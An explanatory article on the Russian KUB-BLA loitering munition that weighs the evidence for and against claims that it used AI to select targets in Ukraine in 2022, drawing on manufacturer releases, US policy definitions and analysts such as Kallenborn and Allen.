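# The ZALA KUB-BLA loitering munition and the dispute over its AI target recognition

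## What the KUB-BLA is and what its makers announced in 2019

The KUB-BLA is a small Russian attack drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits its target. The Russian drone manufacturer ZALA Aero developed it. The Kalashnikov Concern, which then owned ZALA, first showed it in February 2019 at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Wrecks of the drone appeared in Kyiv in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and analysts began to debate whether Russia had used a weapon that chooses its own targets with artificial intelligence. Part of that debate concerns two 2019 announcements, one about the KUB-BLA and the other about an image-recognition system from the same company.

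The 2019 drone goes by several names in English. "Kub" is Russian for "cube" and BLA is the Russian abbreviation for an unmanned aerial vehicle, so some writers call it Kub or KUB-UAV. Others write KYB-UAV because the Cyrillic letters of "Kub" look like the Latin letters KYB.

ZALA joined Kalashnikov, the maker of the AK-47 rifle, in January 2015. Kalashnikov belongs to Rostec, a state corporation founded in 2007 to promote the development, production and export of Russian high-technology goods, military and civilian. In its press release for the Abu Dhabi fair, Rostec (2019) reported more than 700 organisations in the group and revenue of about 1.6 trillion roubles for 2017. Because of this ownership, Rostec executives, not ZALA's engineers, made several of the early public statements about the drone.

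### The weapon

A loitering munition is an expendable drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. It can take off before it has a target, whereas a gunner needs one before firing an ordinary artillery shell. Novichkov (2021) puts the KUB-BLA in this category in *Army 2021*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. Russian officials and journalists have more often called it a "kamikaze" or "suicide" drone.

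Rostec announced that the KUB-BLA carries a 3 kg payload and flies for 30 minutes at between 80 and 130 km/h. It gave the drone's dimensions as 1,210 × 950 × 165 mm, which Novichkov identifies as length, wingspan and diameter. The drone has an electric motor, which is consistent with Rostec's claim that it flies noiselessly. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Russia's top brass, Kalashnikov gunmaker discuss deliveries of 'kamikaze' drones to troops* (2019) that the drone can dive steeply onto a tank's turret, where the armour is thinnest. The Rostec manager Sergei Abramov gave TASS a more modest list of targets: lightly armoured vehicles, fortifications and other small objects on the ground.

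Suppose a crew launches the drone 20 km from its target area. At 130 km/h, the flight takes about 9 minutes, which leaves about 21 minutes to search or circle. At 80 km/h, the flight takes 15 minutes and leaves 15. These estimates of search time are probably too high, since they assume the battery lasts half an hour at any speed.

They also leave out the drone's operational range, which Defence Blog's *Kalashnikov promotes its 'suicide drone' in the MENA region* (2019) put at only 7 km. The battery is probably not what limits the range, because even at its slowest the drone would cover 40 km in half an hour. The reach of the radio link to the operator is one possible reason, but the article doesn't explain the limit. At top speed, the drone would reach a target 7 km away in a little over 3 minutes, with nearly 27 minutes of flight time left.

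Rostec said in February 2019 that the drone had been successfully tested and was ready for use, but the Russian military's own trials took longer. ZALA's director general, Alexander Zakharov, told Novichkov in August 2021 that the main stage of state testing was complete and that the military had asked for changes, including a version for ships.

### Four ways to reach a target

During the minutes over the target area, someone or something has to settle what the drone will hit, unless a person did so before launch. There are four ways of arranging this:

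1. The drone flies to coordinates that a person typed in beforehand and dives at that point. It needs no camera for this. If the target was a truck and the truck has driven off, the drone hits empty ground.
2. An operator watches live video from the drone, picks out a target and marks it on the screen. Target-tracking software then keeps the drone aimed at the marked object during the dive. The software does not have to establish what the object is. It only has to follow the same patch of the image from one frame to the next.
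3. Target-recognition software searches the video and assigns what it finds to a class or type, such as "tank". It proposes a target to the operator, and the drone attacks only if the operator approves.
4. The software searches the video, selects a target and attacks it, and nobody approves the choice.

In the first three cases a person decides on the target by typing in coordinates, marking an object or accepting a proposal. Military writers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must approve each attack. The last two cases can use the same camera and recognition software, and may differ only in whether the drone waits for a person's approval.

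Only the fourth is an autonomous weapon as defined in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on such weapons. The directive, in force since 25 January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The directive's glossary defines selecting as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

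A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It can find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and steer itself to the target in the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A drone that recognises tanks and then waits for approval is therefore semi-autonomous, however good its recognition is.

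Under the same glossary, an operator who sends a drone against one particular formation of tanks has selected a target, but one who sends it against any tank of a certain model has not, because a general class or type of target does not count as a specific group. In the second case the software would select the target, so the weapon would be autonomous even though a person had told it what kind of thing to look for. A weapon that attacks unless an operator stops it is also autonomous, under the sub-heading "operator-supervised". The directive's approval rules for autonomous weapons also cover weapons with both kinds of mode, such as a drone that usually waits for an operator's approval but has a setting for attacking without it.

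The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. A crude sensor that triggered an attack on anything warm would count as autonomous, while an excellent recognition program that only made suggestions would not. The American definition does not bind Russia, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

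The American directive may also change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026.

### The KUB-BLA announcement of February 2019

The press release for the Abu Dhabi fair describes the KUB-BLA as a "high-precision unmanned attack complex" for use against distant ground targets. It is dated 17 February 2019 in the copies from Aviation & Defence Universe's *Kalashnikov demonstrated KUB-BLA at IDEX 2019* (2019) and MENADEFENSE's *Kalashnikov Concern created KYB-UAV* (2019).

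One sentence in the 2019 announcement deals with guidance. In Rostec's English version, the drone delivers its "special load" either to "manually set target coordinates" or "to the image from the guidance target load". The second phrase is hard to follow because the translation is too literal. The Russian term for a payload, meaning whatever a drone carries to do its job, translates word for word as "target load". The "special load" is evidently the warhead, and the "guidance target load" a camera or other sensor. Defence Blog quoted a clearer version from a company statement, in which the target coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image".

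According to the release, a person can enter the target's coordinates, or the coordinates can come from an image taken by the drone's own sensor. Neither English version specifies who or what picks the target out of that image.

The release does not mention artificial intelligence or object recognition. Its closest phrase is "intellectual weapons", which Defence Blog's article renders as "smart weapon", a common term for many kinds of guided munitions. Rostec listed the drone's advantages as covert launch, high accuracy, noiselessness and ease of use. Sergey Chemezov, Rostec's chief executive, called the drone a step towards a completely new way of fighting. He also said that it would reach its target whatever the terrain and whether or not the target was concealed, and that it would be very hard for traditional air defences to counter.

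TASS reported on 25 February that after launch the drone can "hover in the air to detect a target" and then attack from above, although a winged drone would circle rather than hover. Neither this wording nor the press release makes clear whether an operator watching the video or software on board detects the target. In the same report, Abramov said that foreign customers were showing great interest and that Kalashnikov was discussing deliveries with Russia's Defence Ministry.

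### The AIVI announcement of August 2019

Six months later ZALA announced a different product, AIVI (Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification), an image-recognition system that runs on board a drone. ZALA Aero's *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* (2019) is dated 27 August 2019, the opening day of the MAKS air show near Moscow, where the company presented the system. The web page was edited in January 2024, so its wording may differ from the original. But Air Recognition (2019) carried a TASS report from the show with the same figures and much of the same phrasing, so the main claims were public at the time.

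On an ordinary reconnaissance flight, a drone sends video to a ground station, where a person watches it. ZALA proposed that software on the drone do much of this monitoring. Several cameras film the ground in every direction beneath the drone, and the software analyses the pictures, detecting objects and recognising them "by class or type in real time". The drone then does not need to send large volumes of video to the ground. In an undated companion text, *Keeping up with the times*, ZALA Aero wrote that the recognition relies on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and that AIVI continues to learn as it encounters new objects.

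ZALA said AIVI multiplies the area a drone can monitor in one flight by 60. The company did not name the drone or camera it used for comparison, but the increase presumably comes from filming everything below at once instead of pointing one camera at one spot. ZALA also said AIVI can recognise and classify more than 1,000 objects simultaneously, some of them moving. It did not state how many kinds of object the software could tell apart, or how often it was wrong.

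ZALA also claimed in the announcement that the system could pick out hidden objects in dense vegetation when looking straight down, and that it could instantly produce orthophotos (aerial images corrected so that they can serve as maps) of up to 100 megapixels. The company promised less work for the operator and said that AIVI could photograph the ground "without direct operator involvement".

ZALA named these uses:

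- aerial reconnaissance
- rescue operations at sea and on land, including the coordination of search teams
- searching for people in dense vegetation or in populated areas
- environmental monitoring, with fires, illegal dumps, deforestation and oil spills as examples
- detecting objects of a required type and class in towns, cities and forests

Both armies and fire brigades can use reconnaissance, and the last item is broad enough to include military vehicles. ZALA did not explicitly state either military use. The announcement ends with a line about saving lives where every second counts.

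The English page describes AIVI as operating "in conjunction with existing primary targets", which most likely means that it works alongside the main camera or other equipment that a drone already carries. A reader could take the phrase to mean that AIVI works with weapons, but the wording looks like the same translation problem as in the February release. UAS Vision (2019), a trade site that reported on the system for the air show, printed "existing main target loads", and ZALA's companion text has "existing primary target payloads". ZALA did not list the drones that would carry AIVI, and neither of its two texts mentions the KUB-BLA or any other weapon.

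## The case that Russia may have used an autonomous weapon in Ukraine

### The wrecks in Kyiv

On 12 March 2022, just over two weeks after the full-scale invasion began, a photograph of a damaged drone appeared on Telegram. It apparently showed a KUB-BLA in Podil, a neighbourhood of Kyiv, according to Drone Wars UK's *Loitering munitions, the Ukraine war, and the drift towards ‘killer robots’* (2022). More pictures followed on Telegram and Twitter, showing damaged drones that had apparently crashed or been shot down, according to WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022).

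*A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022), published in the American magazine Fortune, described one of the wrecks lying on its back in a Kyiv street, its nose crushed, its rear propeller twisted and its warhead unexploded. Kahn suggested that it had malfunctioned or that Ukrainian forces had shot it down. *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* (Burt, 2023) reproduced a photograph from Ukraine's defence ministry of a KUB-BLA, captioned as shot down over Kyiv that month. All of these drones had failed, since a KUB-BLA that reaches its target explodes and probably leaves little to photograph.

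People outside government were the first to identify the KUB-BLA in Ukraine. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article started the public debate, credited "open-source analysts", who work from public photographs and video, while Kahn credited weapons experts on social media. The military analyst Rob Lee had been posting images of the drone in Ukraine since March, according to the trade site Defense Mirror. WIRED cautioned that no official source had yet verified the images and that there was no evidence of Russia using the drone widely.

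The identification of the drone as a KUB-BLA seems to have been right. Later in 2022, Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* that Kalashnikov had bragged about the drone's recent use in Ukraine. Allen disputed the claim about artificial intelligence but not the identification.

### Kallenborn's argument

On 15 March, three days after the Podil photograph appeared, Kallenborn published *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He was a research affiliate with START, an American consortium that studies terrorism.

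Kallenborn wrote that analysts had recognised a new kind of Russian drone in pictures of a crumpled airframe. Its manufacturer, he wrote, says that it "can select and strike targets through inputted coordinates or autonomously". When soldiers upload an image, it can use artificial intelligence to recognise and classify objects in real time. Kallenborn took this description from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and noted that PAX had cited Jane's International Defence Review, a defence magazine. He concluded that analysts "appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield".

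In a passage that Daily Kos' *Ukraine update* (2022) quotes, he wrote that if the analysts were right, the event showed that autonomous weapons using artificial intelligence "are here" and that the technology "is proliferating fast".

Even if the wreck was a KUB-BLA and the KUB-BLA could recognise objects, the argument has two gaps. The recognition software may only propose targets to an operator, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the American directive. And a drone that can attack without approval may still have been under an operator's control on the day it crashed. Kallenborn acknowledged the second gap. He wrote "may have used" in his title, and Drone Wars UK reported that he accepts in the article that there was not yet any evidence of whether the crashed drone had operated in an autonomous mode.

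The word "autonomously" closes the first gap, and Kallenborn attributed that claim to the manufacturer. But the February 2019 announcement did not specify who or what finds the target in the sensor's image, so "autonomously" is a generous interpretation of its wording.

Kallenborn used a looser standard when he spoke to WIRED the same week. He described a killer robot as "artificial intelligence fused with weapons" and said the technology exists and is in use. A drone that identifies a tank and then waits for a soldier's approval would meet that description. A killer robot in this sense could therefore have reached Kyiv even if a Russian operator chose every target. The Bulletin article had made the stronger claim about weapons that select and strike targets.

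He also told WIRED that it may be difficult to determine when a weapon has used full autonomy to kill. This applies to his own example, because a drone that waits for human approval can carry the same equipment as one that does not. A lack of proof in March 2022 was therefore to be expected whether or not Russia had let the drone attack without approval.

Kallenborn thought armies might not want such weapons. In April, he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *War ethics* that good commanders want to be able to "carefully calibrate the tempo and severity of a conflict". An autonomous weapon takes away some of that control because commanders don't decide when it attacks.

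### How the claim about artificial intelligence spread

Kallenborn's sentence about the drone's abilities combines the claim that soldiers can upload a picture of a target with the claim that the drone recognises and classifies objects in real time. These claims have separate histories.

The claim about an uploaded picture goes back to an article by Kyle Mizokami in the American magazine Popular Mechanics, dated 20 February 2019, three days after the press release for the Abu Dhabi fair. The article survives in a reprint, RNT Foundation's *Russian Jam/Spoof-proof Kamikaze Drones?* (2019). Citing Kalashnikov, Mizokami wrote that the KUB-BLA could attack a target "based on an image uploaded to the control system". He added that, "if true", operators could choose a picture of, for example, an American M-ATV armoured vehicle, and the drone would look for similar vehicles. He did not mention artificial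 intelligence, and he noted that such target recognition was increasingly common in anti-tank missiles.

Mizokami probably misread an awkward translation, unless Kalashnikov told him more than it had put in the release. In the release, the image comes from the drone's own sensor, but in his version a person supplies it to the drone. An operator needs the sensor's image to mark a target on live video, so the company's wording is compatible with a weapon that has no target recognition. A reference picture loaded before launch is useful only if software on the drone compares it with what the camera sees.

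Almost three years later, *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a report for PAX and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, described ten military systems using company websites and the specialist press. In the entry on the KUB-BLA, Kayser repeated the claim about the uploaded picture and cited Mizokami's article. He kept the attribution to Kalashnikov but dropped the "if true".

Kayser next wrote that the drone "reportedly has AI visual identification" and can perform "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". He cited Dmitry Fediushko's article "ZALA Aero pursues AI-driven detection system, containerised UAV assembly facility", from the October 2019 issue of Jane's International Defence Review. The title mentions a detection system and a factory but not the KUB-BLA. ZALA had presented AIVI less than two months earlier, and "AI visual identification" is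 almost exactly what the abbreviation stands for, so the part of the article that Kayser used was probably about AIVI.

Kayser's entry also describes how the drone gets its coordinates in two different ways. In the overview, the operator specifies them or they are "acquired from the targeting payload", which is close to the company's wording. Under the heading "Autonomy", the second option is instead "acquired through automatic target recognition". Kayser cited the same ZALA product page for both. In ZALA's description, as Daily Kos quoted it in March 2022, coordinates are "set manually or based on an image from a target guidance payload", with no mention of automatic recognition. The claim about automatic recognition looks like Kayser's interpretation.

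Kayser did not state in the entry whether an operator has to approve an attack, but did discuss approval for the report's other three loitering munitions (the Australian Drone 40, the Israeli Mini Harpy and the Turkish Kargu). The omission may only reflect how little the Russian company had published, but a reader comparing the four could easily take it to mean that the KUB-BLA needs no approval.

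Kayser qualified his claims in the report's introduction and conclusion, several pages away from the entry on the KUB-BLA. He warned that some companies use "autonomy" as a marketing term and that promotional literature does not always make clear how much a weapon does automatically. He also concluded that most of the ten systems still allow for human decision-making when force is applied.

They do not appear in the sentence in which Kallenborn cited PAX. He also merged Kayser's two claims into one, that the drone recognises objects *when* soldiers give it an uploaded image, and attributed all of it to Jane's. Kayser's endnotes cite Jane's only for the recognition and Popular Mechanics for the uploaded image. The merged version describes a more capable and coherent weapon than either source does alone, one in which a soldier supplies a picture and artificial intelligence searches for a match.

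WIRED made a similar claim, citing ZALA's promotional material. Its story opens with a drone that "boasts the ability to identify targets using artificial intelligence" and quotes the company as claiming "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". The same words describe AIVI, another ZALA product, in an announcement that UAS Vision printed in August 2019. WIRED also reported that ZALA first demonstrated the KUB-BLA at a Russian air show in 2019. The drone was first shown in Abu Dhabi, and ZALA launched AIVI at a Russian air show that year, so the reporter may have confused the two products.

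Kallenborn relied on PAX and Jane's for the drone's recognition ability, and WIRED relied on ZALA. Both accounts probably go back to ZALA's publicity for AIVI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

WIRED included the important caveat that it was unclear whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine, and it quoted several experts who doubted that the KUB-BLA could do what its maker claimed. Allen complained that other outlets repeated the story without the caveat, but at least one, Futurism, strengthened it. WIRED had written of a "difficulty" in determining when a weapon is fully autonomous, and Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* said this might be "nearly impossible".

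The claim about the drone's abilities also became firmer as others repeated it. Neowin's *AI in warfare* places ZALA's claim at a 2019 demonstration of the drone rather than in promotional material. 21st Century Tech's *Russia May Have Used an Artificial Intelligence Killer Drone in Ukraine*, a blog post about Kallenborn's article, calls the KUB-BLA "a known artificial intelligence (AI) weapon system", though it adds that nobody had determined whether this particular drone was using AI to pick its targets.

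In a list of AI-enabled weapons in his 29 March Fortune article, Kahn attributed to ZALA the statement that an operator can load an image before launch and the drone "can then autonomously locate similar targets on the battlefield". Mizokami had presented this as an inference from a claim that he was not sure was true.

However, Kahn also explained that some loitering munitions have software that searches for particular kinds of target, while others leave the search to an operator watching the video. In either case, he said, the drone dives only after the operator has chosen to attack. By this account, the KUB-BLA is not an autonomous weapon, despite its impressive target recognition.

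### The campaigners' wider argument

Opponents of autonomous weapons could accept Kahn's account and still be alarmed. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which takes part in the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told Kahn that a person still chooses what a loitering munition attacks, "but it is easy to remove that".

She argues that the operator may have little left to do. Suppose a drone flies to an area by itself, searches the ground and finds a tank, but requires an operator's approval to attack. An engineer would only have to remove the approval step to make it autonomous. Drone Wars UK argued that "minor technical upgrades" would be enough, and Kayser wrote that many of the systems in his report could be configured to work without a human decision.

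Militaries also have reasons to make the change. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that automation is making battle too fast for people to respond effectively without artificial intelligence to help them find targets. Each such advance creates demand for another. Allen, who doubted that the KUB-BLA was autonomous, said that if an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, an army has good reason to want a drone that can operate without it.

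Coyle also complained that, without clear regulation, nobody knows "where the red lines are". By then, a UN committee had been debating autonomous weapons for more than eight years. As many as 66 countries favoured a ban, Kahn reported, but the committee works by consensus, and the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel and India opposed any restrictions. No treaty therefore specifically forbade an army from removing the approval step, although the general laws of war would still apply to any resulting attack.

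The campaigners fear both mistakes and deliberate mass killing. Kahn gave the example of software that correctly identifies an enemy tank but does not detect that it is parked next to a kindergarten. Neowin's story about the KUB-BLA quoted a general statement on robotic warfare by Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who called human control "essential to minimising civilian deaths". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons, was more worried about swarms of cheap drones. He called them a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction" and told WIRED that autonomous weapons would spread further unless more Western countries supported a ban.

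Dagan Lev Ari of the Israeli manufacturer UVision, by contrast, told Kahn that the company was adding target recognition to its loitering munitions to help operators decide, and that "we don't want the munition to attack by itself". One reason he gave was that a tank the software finds might already be out of action, while another one nearby is the real threat. This is a good reason to keep an operator when the radio link works, but a weaker one when the link is jammed and the munition must either attack by itself or not attack at all.

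The argument is strong for loitering munitions in general but harder to apply to the KUB-BLA. The operator's approval is easy to remove only if the drone's software can already find targets. If the software only tracks a target that an operator has marked on a screen, someone would first have to build and train a recognition system. So the claim that the KUB-BLA was one small change away from autonomy depends on the same doubtful evidence about its artificial intelligence as Kallenborn's claim. Drone Wars UK accepted much of this. It thought the manufacturer's claims "almost certainly exaggerated" and based its case on the direction in which weapons were developing.

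Campaigners now have better evidence of a move toward autonomous weapons than the Podil wreck. Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U, which is a different model from the KUB-BLA, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

UN News (2025) reported in June 2025 that, after 11 years of talks, countries had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons or on regulating their use. On 25 August 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint call for bans and restrictions, though not a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

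## The case that a human operator chose the targets

Gregory Allen, who directed the AI Governance Project at CSIS, published a detailed reply to the killer-robot story in May 2022. He argued that WIRED had relied mainly on the AIVI announcement and the KUB-BLA announcement, and that neither is good evidence that the drone picks targets with artificial intelligence. He gave five reasons:

1. The AIVI announcement never names the KUB-BLA and concerns a product for civilian customers.
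2. The KUB-BLA announcement describes a kind of guidance that is common in weapons without advanced AI.
3. A Rostec executive called the KUB-BLA a Russian "analogue" of the Orbiter 1K, an Israeli loitering munition whose operators pick targets on live video.
4. Recognition software learns from large numbers of pictures, and armies get few chances to photograph enemy equipment from the right angles.
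5. Kalashnikov had advertised autonomy in other weapons, so it would have advertised it in this one.

Allen concluded that a person probably chose each target and that software only kept the drone aimed at it. He compared this to "fire and forget" missiles such as the Javelin and the Stinger. A soldier picks the target, and the missile then follows the target's heat on its own. Dozens of armies have used such missiles for decades, and the American directive doesn't count these weapons as autonomous.

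The points about AIVI and training pictures are relevant only to whether the KUB-BLA had artificial intelligence. The comparison with the Orbiter 1K, the guidance wording and the advertising are also relevant to whether it chose its own targets.

### AIVI and the shortage of training pictures

Allen was right that ZALA did not mention the KUB-BLA in its AIVI announcement. He also wrote that the Russian text mentions no military applications and that ZALA marketed the system to "industrial and agricultural sectors". On the English page, however, ZALA listed aerial reconnaissance and finding people in populated areas, but not farming. The Russian text that Allen read may have differed from the English one.

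A better reason to doubt that the KUB-BLA carried AIVI is that the system needs several cameras, and the drone has little capacity to spare for them. WIRED put the explosive alone at 3 kg, the drone's whole payload. ZALA might have fitted a reduced version with a single camera, but that would have meant putting an expensive search system on a drone that destroys itself.

Allen's point about training pictures applies to any recognition software. A neural network learns to recognise tanks from labelled pictures, which have to resemble what the weapon's camera will see. Satellites photograph foreign armies even in peacetime, so developers of software for satellite images have plenty of material. Those pictures are little help in building software for a small drone that flies low and dives at its target. A company with commercial customers can collect suitable pictures on ordinary flights, but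 an enemy army rarely comes within range of the right cameras before a war.

The shortage was probably less severe for Russia in 2022 than this implies. Much of Ukraine's armour was of Soviet design, and Russia had many of the same vehicles, such as the T-72 tank, which it could photograph from any angle. But software trained on those pictures would have had trouble telling a Ukrainian T-72 from a Russian one, which is a good reason not to let it attack without approval.

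Western equipment was harder to photograph. Allen quoted an unnamed Russian military source who told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Russian drones "will receive" a digital catalogue of images of NATO equipment. The future tense suggests that they did not have one yet.

### The Orbiter 1K comparison

The KUB-BLA announcement does not specify who picks the target, so Allen inferred it from the Orbiter 1K. A Rostec executive, whom Allen did not name, had compared the two drones, and Allen added that they look nearly identical.

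The Israeli company Aeronautics makes the Orbiter 1K. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, a crew controls it from a personal ground station, and it can navigate to its target using its daylight and infrared camera or waypoints that the crew loads beforehand. This closely matches the KUB-BLA announcement, in which the coordinates come from an image or a person sets them manually. If the Russian drone works the same way, the "image" is just what an operator sees on a screen.

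However, the drones differ considerably in size and performance. Aeronautics' brochure *Loitering Munition UAS* (2023) lists a wingspan of 2.9 m and an endurance of up to two hours for the Orbiter 1K. The KUB-BLA has less than half the wingspan and a quarter of the endurance. The Orbiter can also land by parachute and airbag if it finds nothing to attack, while Rostec mentions no way of recovering the KUB-BLA in its release. The executive may have meant only that the two weapons do the same job.

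The manufacturer's early publicity is a bigger problem for Allen's argument. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aeronautics to Unveil Orbiter 1K UAV at Paris Air Show* (2015) describes two ways of using the drone. A crew can give it a specific waypoint, where it detects and destroys a target, or an area, in which case the drone "independently scans the area, detects and destroys the target". Taken literally, the second describes an autonomous weapon, and a Russian analogue might be autonomous too.

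Aeronautics' 2015 claim may have been a loose description of an ordinary search in which an operator watches the video. The company's 2023 brochure advertises "advanced autonomous flight modes" but does not mention automatic target recognition. FlightGlobal reported a "shoot and forget" mode, but also that the operator can bring the drone home if it does not detect its "planned target", which suggests that a person has usually chosen a target before launch. Allen's comparison supports his conclusion only if the 2015 claim was loosely worded in this way.

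### What the "image" is

The "image" in the KUB-BLA announcement could be live video from the drone's camera or a picture that a soldier loads before launch. Kyle Mizokami, writing in Popular Mechanics, took it to mean a preloaded picture.

Rostec's phrase "guidance target load" probably refers to the camera, because "target load" is almost certainly a mistranslation of "payload". The Russian for payload is *tselevaya nagruzka*, and *tsel* means both "target" and "purpose". In the same release, Rostec called ZALA a manufacturer of drones and "unique target loads", which makes sense only if the phrase means payloads.

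A caption on Military.com, *New Russian UCAS Precisely Hits Ground Targets*, uses the same clearer wording that Defence Blog quoted. A 2021 report by TASS and the defence site Army Recognition says the coordinates are "preset manually or by the image", which is the wording that best fits the idea of an uploaded picture. "Preset" suggests that someone sets the coordinates before launch. But even in this wording, the image is a source of coordinates, not an example of what the drone should look for.

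The company's wording therefore favours a picture from a camera, but that picture may not have been live video. *ZALA Lancet drone*, a 2019 article by ZALA Aero about its next loitering munition, says that "unlike" the KUB-BLA, the Lancet has a television guidance channel and keeps video contact with its operator until it hits the target. The KUB-BLA therefore either sent no live video or lost it before impact. This casts some doubt on Allen's account, in which an operator selected a target on the video feed. If no picture reached an operator, onboard software would have had to find the target in the image, which is closer to Kallenborn's account.

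A simpler explanation is that someone finds a target in a picture, works out its coordinates and sends the drone to that point. This fits the wording about coordinates better than either of the other accounts. The picture could come from the KUB-BLA before its dive, or perhaps from another drone. Russian forces seem to have used the Lancet with a second drone in Syria. Army Recognition reported in 2021 that Russian television showed an accompanying drone spotting a pickup truck, which the Lancet then destroyed.

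A weapon that flies to a fixed point will miss a vehicle that drives away. In August 2022, Kalashnikov's president, Alan Lushnikov, said that neither the KUB nor the Lancet was designed to hit moving targets, and called this "a feature" and not a flaw, according to Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group plans to further develop loitering munitions*. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia's First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) presents electro-optical guidance against moving targets as the "fundamental difference" of a later model, the KUB-10ME, so the older drone presumably lacked it.

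Not all the evidence supports this case. Army Recognition's *Russia armed forces have tested in Syria serial production of kamikaze drones* (2022) reports that in April 2022 the Russian military expert Nikolai Poroskov described the KUB-BLA as having an autopilot with satellite guidance "or an optical system". He did not explain what the optical system does, so it could be a seeker that steers the dive or just a camera for finding coordinates.

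If the drone only flew to coordinates, it needed neither target recognition nor the target lock Allen described. He would then be wrong about how it attacks but probably right that a person chose the target.

### The Lancet advertisement

Allen thought it would be odd for Kalashnikov to build an AI-guided KUB-BLA and promote it to Russian and foreign customers without mentioning its most impressive feature. The company promoted autonomy in other weapons. In June 2019, four months after the KUB-BLA's debut, it announced the Lancet in a press release that UAS Vision printed. It called the Lancet "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target" and listed three targeting systems, one using coordinates, one using optical and electronic sensors, and one combining the two. Kalashnikov had also talked openly about developing a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks.

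A weaker version of the Lancet claim appears in Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov completes kamikaze ZALA drone trials* (2019), which cites a TASS report that the drone could independently detect "the assigned target". Under the American directive, such a drone would be autonomous only if the person assigned it a type of vehicle rather than one particular vehicle. Army Recognition reported in June 2022 that Kalashnikov's director general, Vladimir Dmitriyev, said an operator can control the Lancet even in the last stage of its flight.

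Exaggeration of this kind helps Allen's argument. If Kalashnikov was willing to call a weapon autonomous when an operator could steer it to the end of its flight, it had even less reason to understate the KUB-BLA's autonomy.

But ZALA did say a little about what the KUB-BLA could do. In its 2019 article on the Lancet, it defined "barrage munitions", its term for loitering munitions, as drones that can fly over a battlefield for a long time, "independently detecting a target" and destroying it if necessary. It then named the KUB-BLA as an earlier weapon of this type. In December 2021 the company's press office also said that the KUB-BLA could operate as part of a swarm, according to Army Recognition. These are vague claims about a class of weapons and about drones flying together, and ZALA did not mention target recognition in either. Still, Allen's argument depends on the advertising being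 clearer than it was.

A lack of advertising would also be weak evidence against a secret upgrade. A company would probably advertise target recognition in an export drone, but it would be much less likely to do so if the Russian military had ordered the feature for its own use and wanted it kept quiet. The military did ask for changes to the KUB-BLA during its trials, so the drones in Kyiv may not have matched the one that Rostec showed in Abu Dhabi. Allen accepted that an upgrade was possible but called it doubtful because nobody had produced any evidence of one.

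Lushnikov's August 2022 interview, given after Allen wrote, is better evidence than the silence. He said that manufacturers around the world were developing guidance that lets a missile recognise a target by its image without an operator's help. "This is where we are moving toward", he said of his own company. He had just been discussing an anti-tank missile, so he may not have had drones in mind. But if the company's drones had been recognising targets in Ukraine since March, it would be strange for its president to describe this capability as something the company was still moving toward.

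Kalashnikov later advertised AI in a KUB, claiming in August 2026 that the KUB-10ME had an AI-supported homing seeker (Rozouvan, 2026, *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*, Janes). This supports Allen's view of how the company behaves, though it had more reason to advertise AI in 2026 than in 2019.

### Horowitz and Bendett

Allen's reading of the publicity fits what two specialists had told WIRED in March 2022. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who follows military technology, said that companies "talk up their autonomous features". He said the autonomy often consists of correcting the flight path and manoeuvring to hit a target that a human operator has identified.

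A drone in a crosswind has to adjust its course many times a minute, and software can do this without any information about what is at its destination. A manufacturer can truthfully call such a drone autonomous, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it chooses its targets. Horowitz was describing a general pattern rather than the internal workings of the KUB-BLA, but the pattern does seem to be common. Bode and Watts (2023) found in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's authorisation to strike.

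Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military at the American think tank CNA, doubted that Russia would use a drone with advanced autonomy in such a chaotic battle. Russia was coordinating its air operations badly, and he asked how a drone could make sense of what was happening on the ground when Russian soldiers, with all their means of gathering information, could not.

Software trained to recognise intact tanks in open country may fail among burnt-out wrecks, smoke and similar vehicles from both armies. A commander who knows this has reason to keep an operator in charge. But Bendett's argument is about how Russia would use the drone, not whether the drone has an autonomous mode, which a cautious army could leave switched off. The argument also depends on Russian commanders caring enough about mistakes, and Allen was less confident that they would. He pointed out that Russian forces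 had routinely attacked residential neighbourhoods and hospitals, and saw little reason to doubt that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons if they gave him an advantage.

### Autonomy without modern AI

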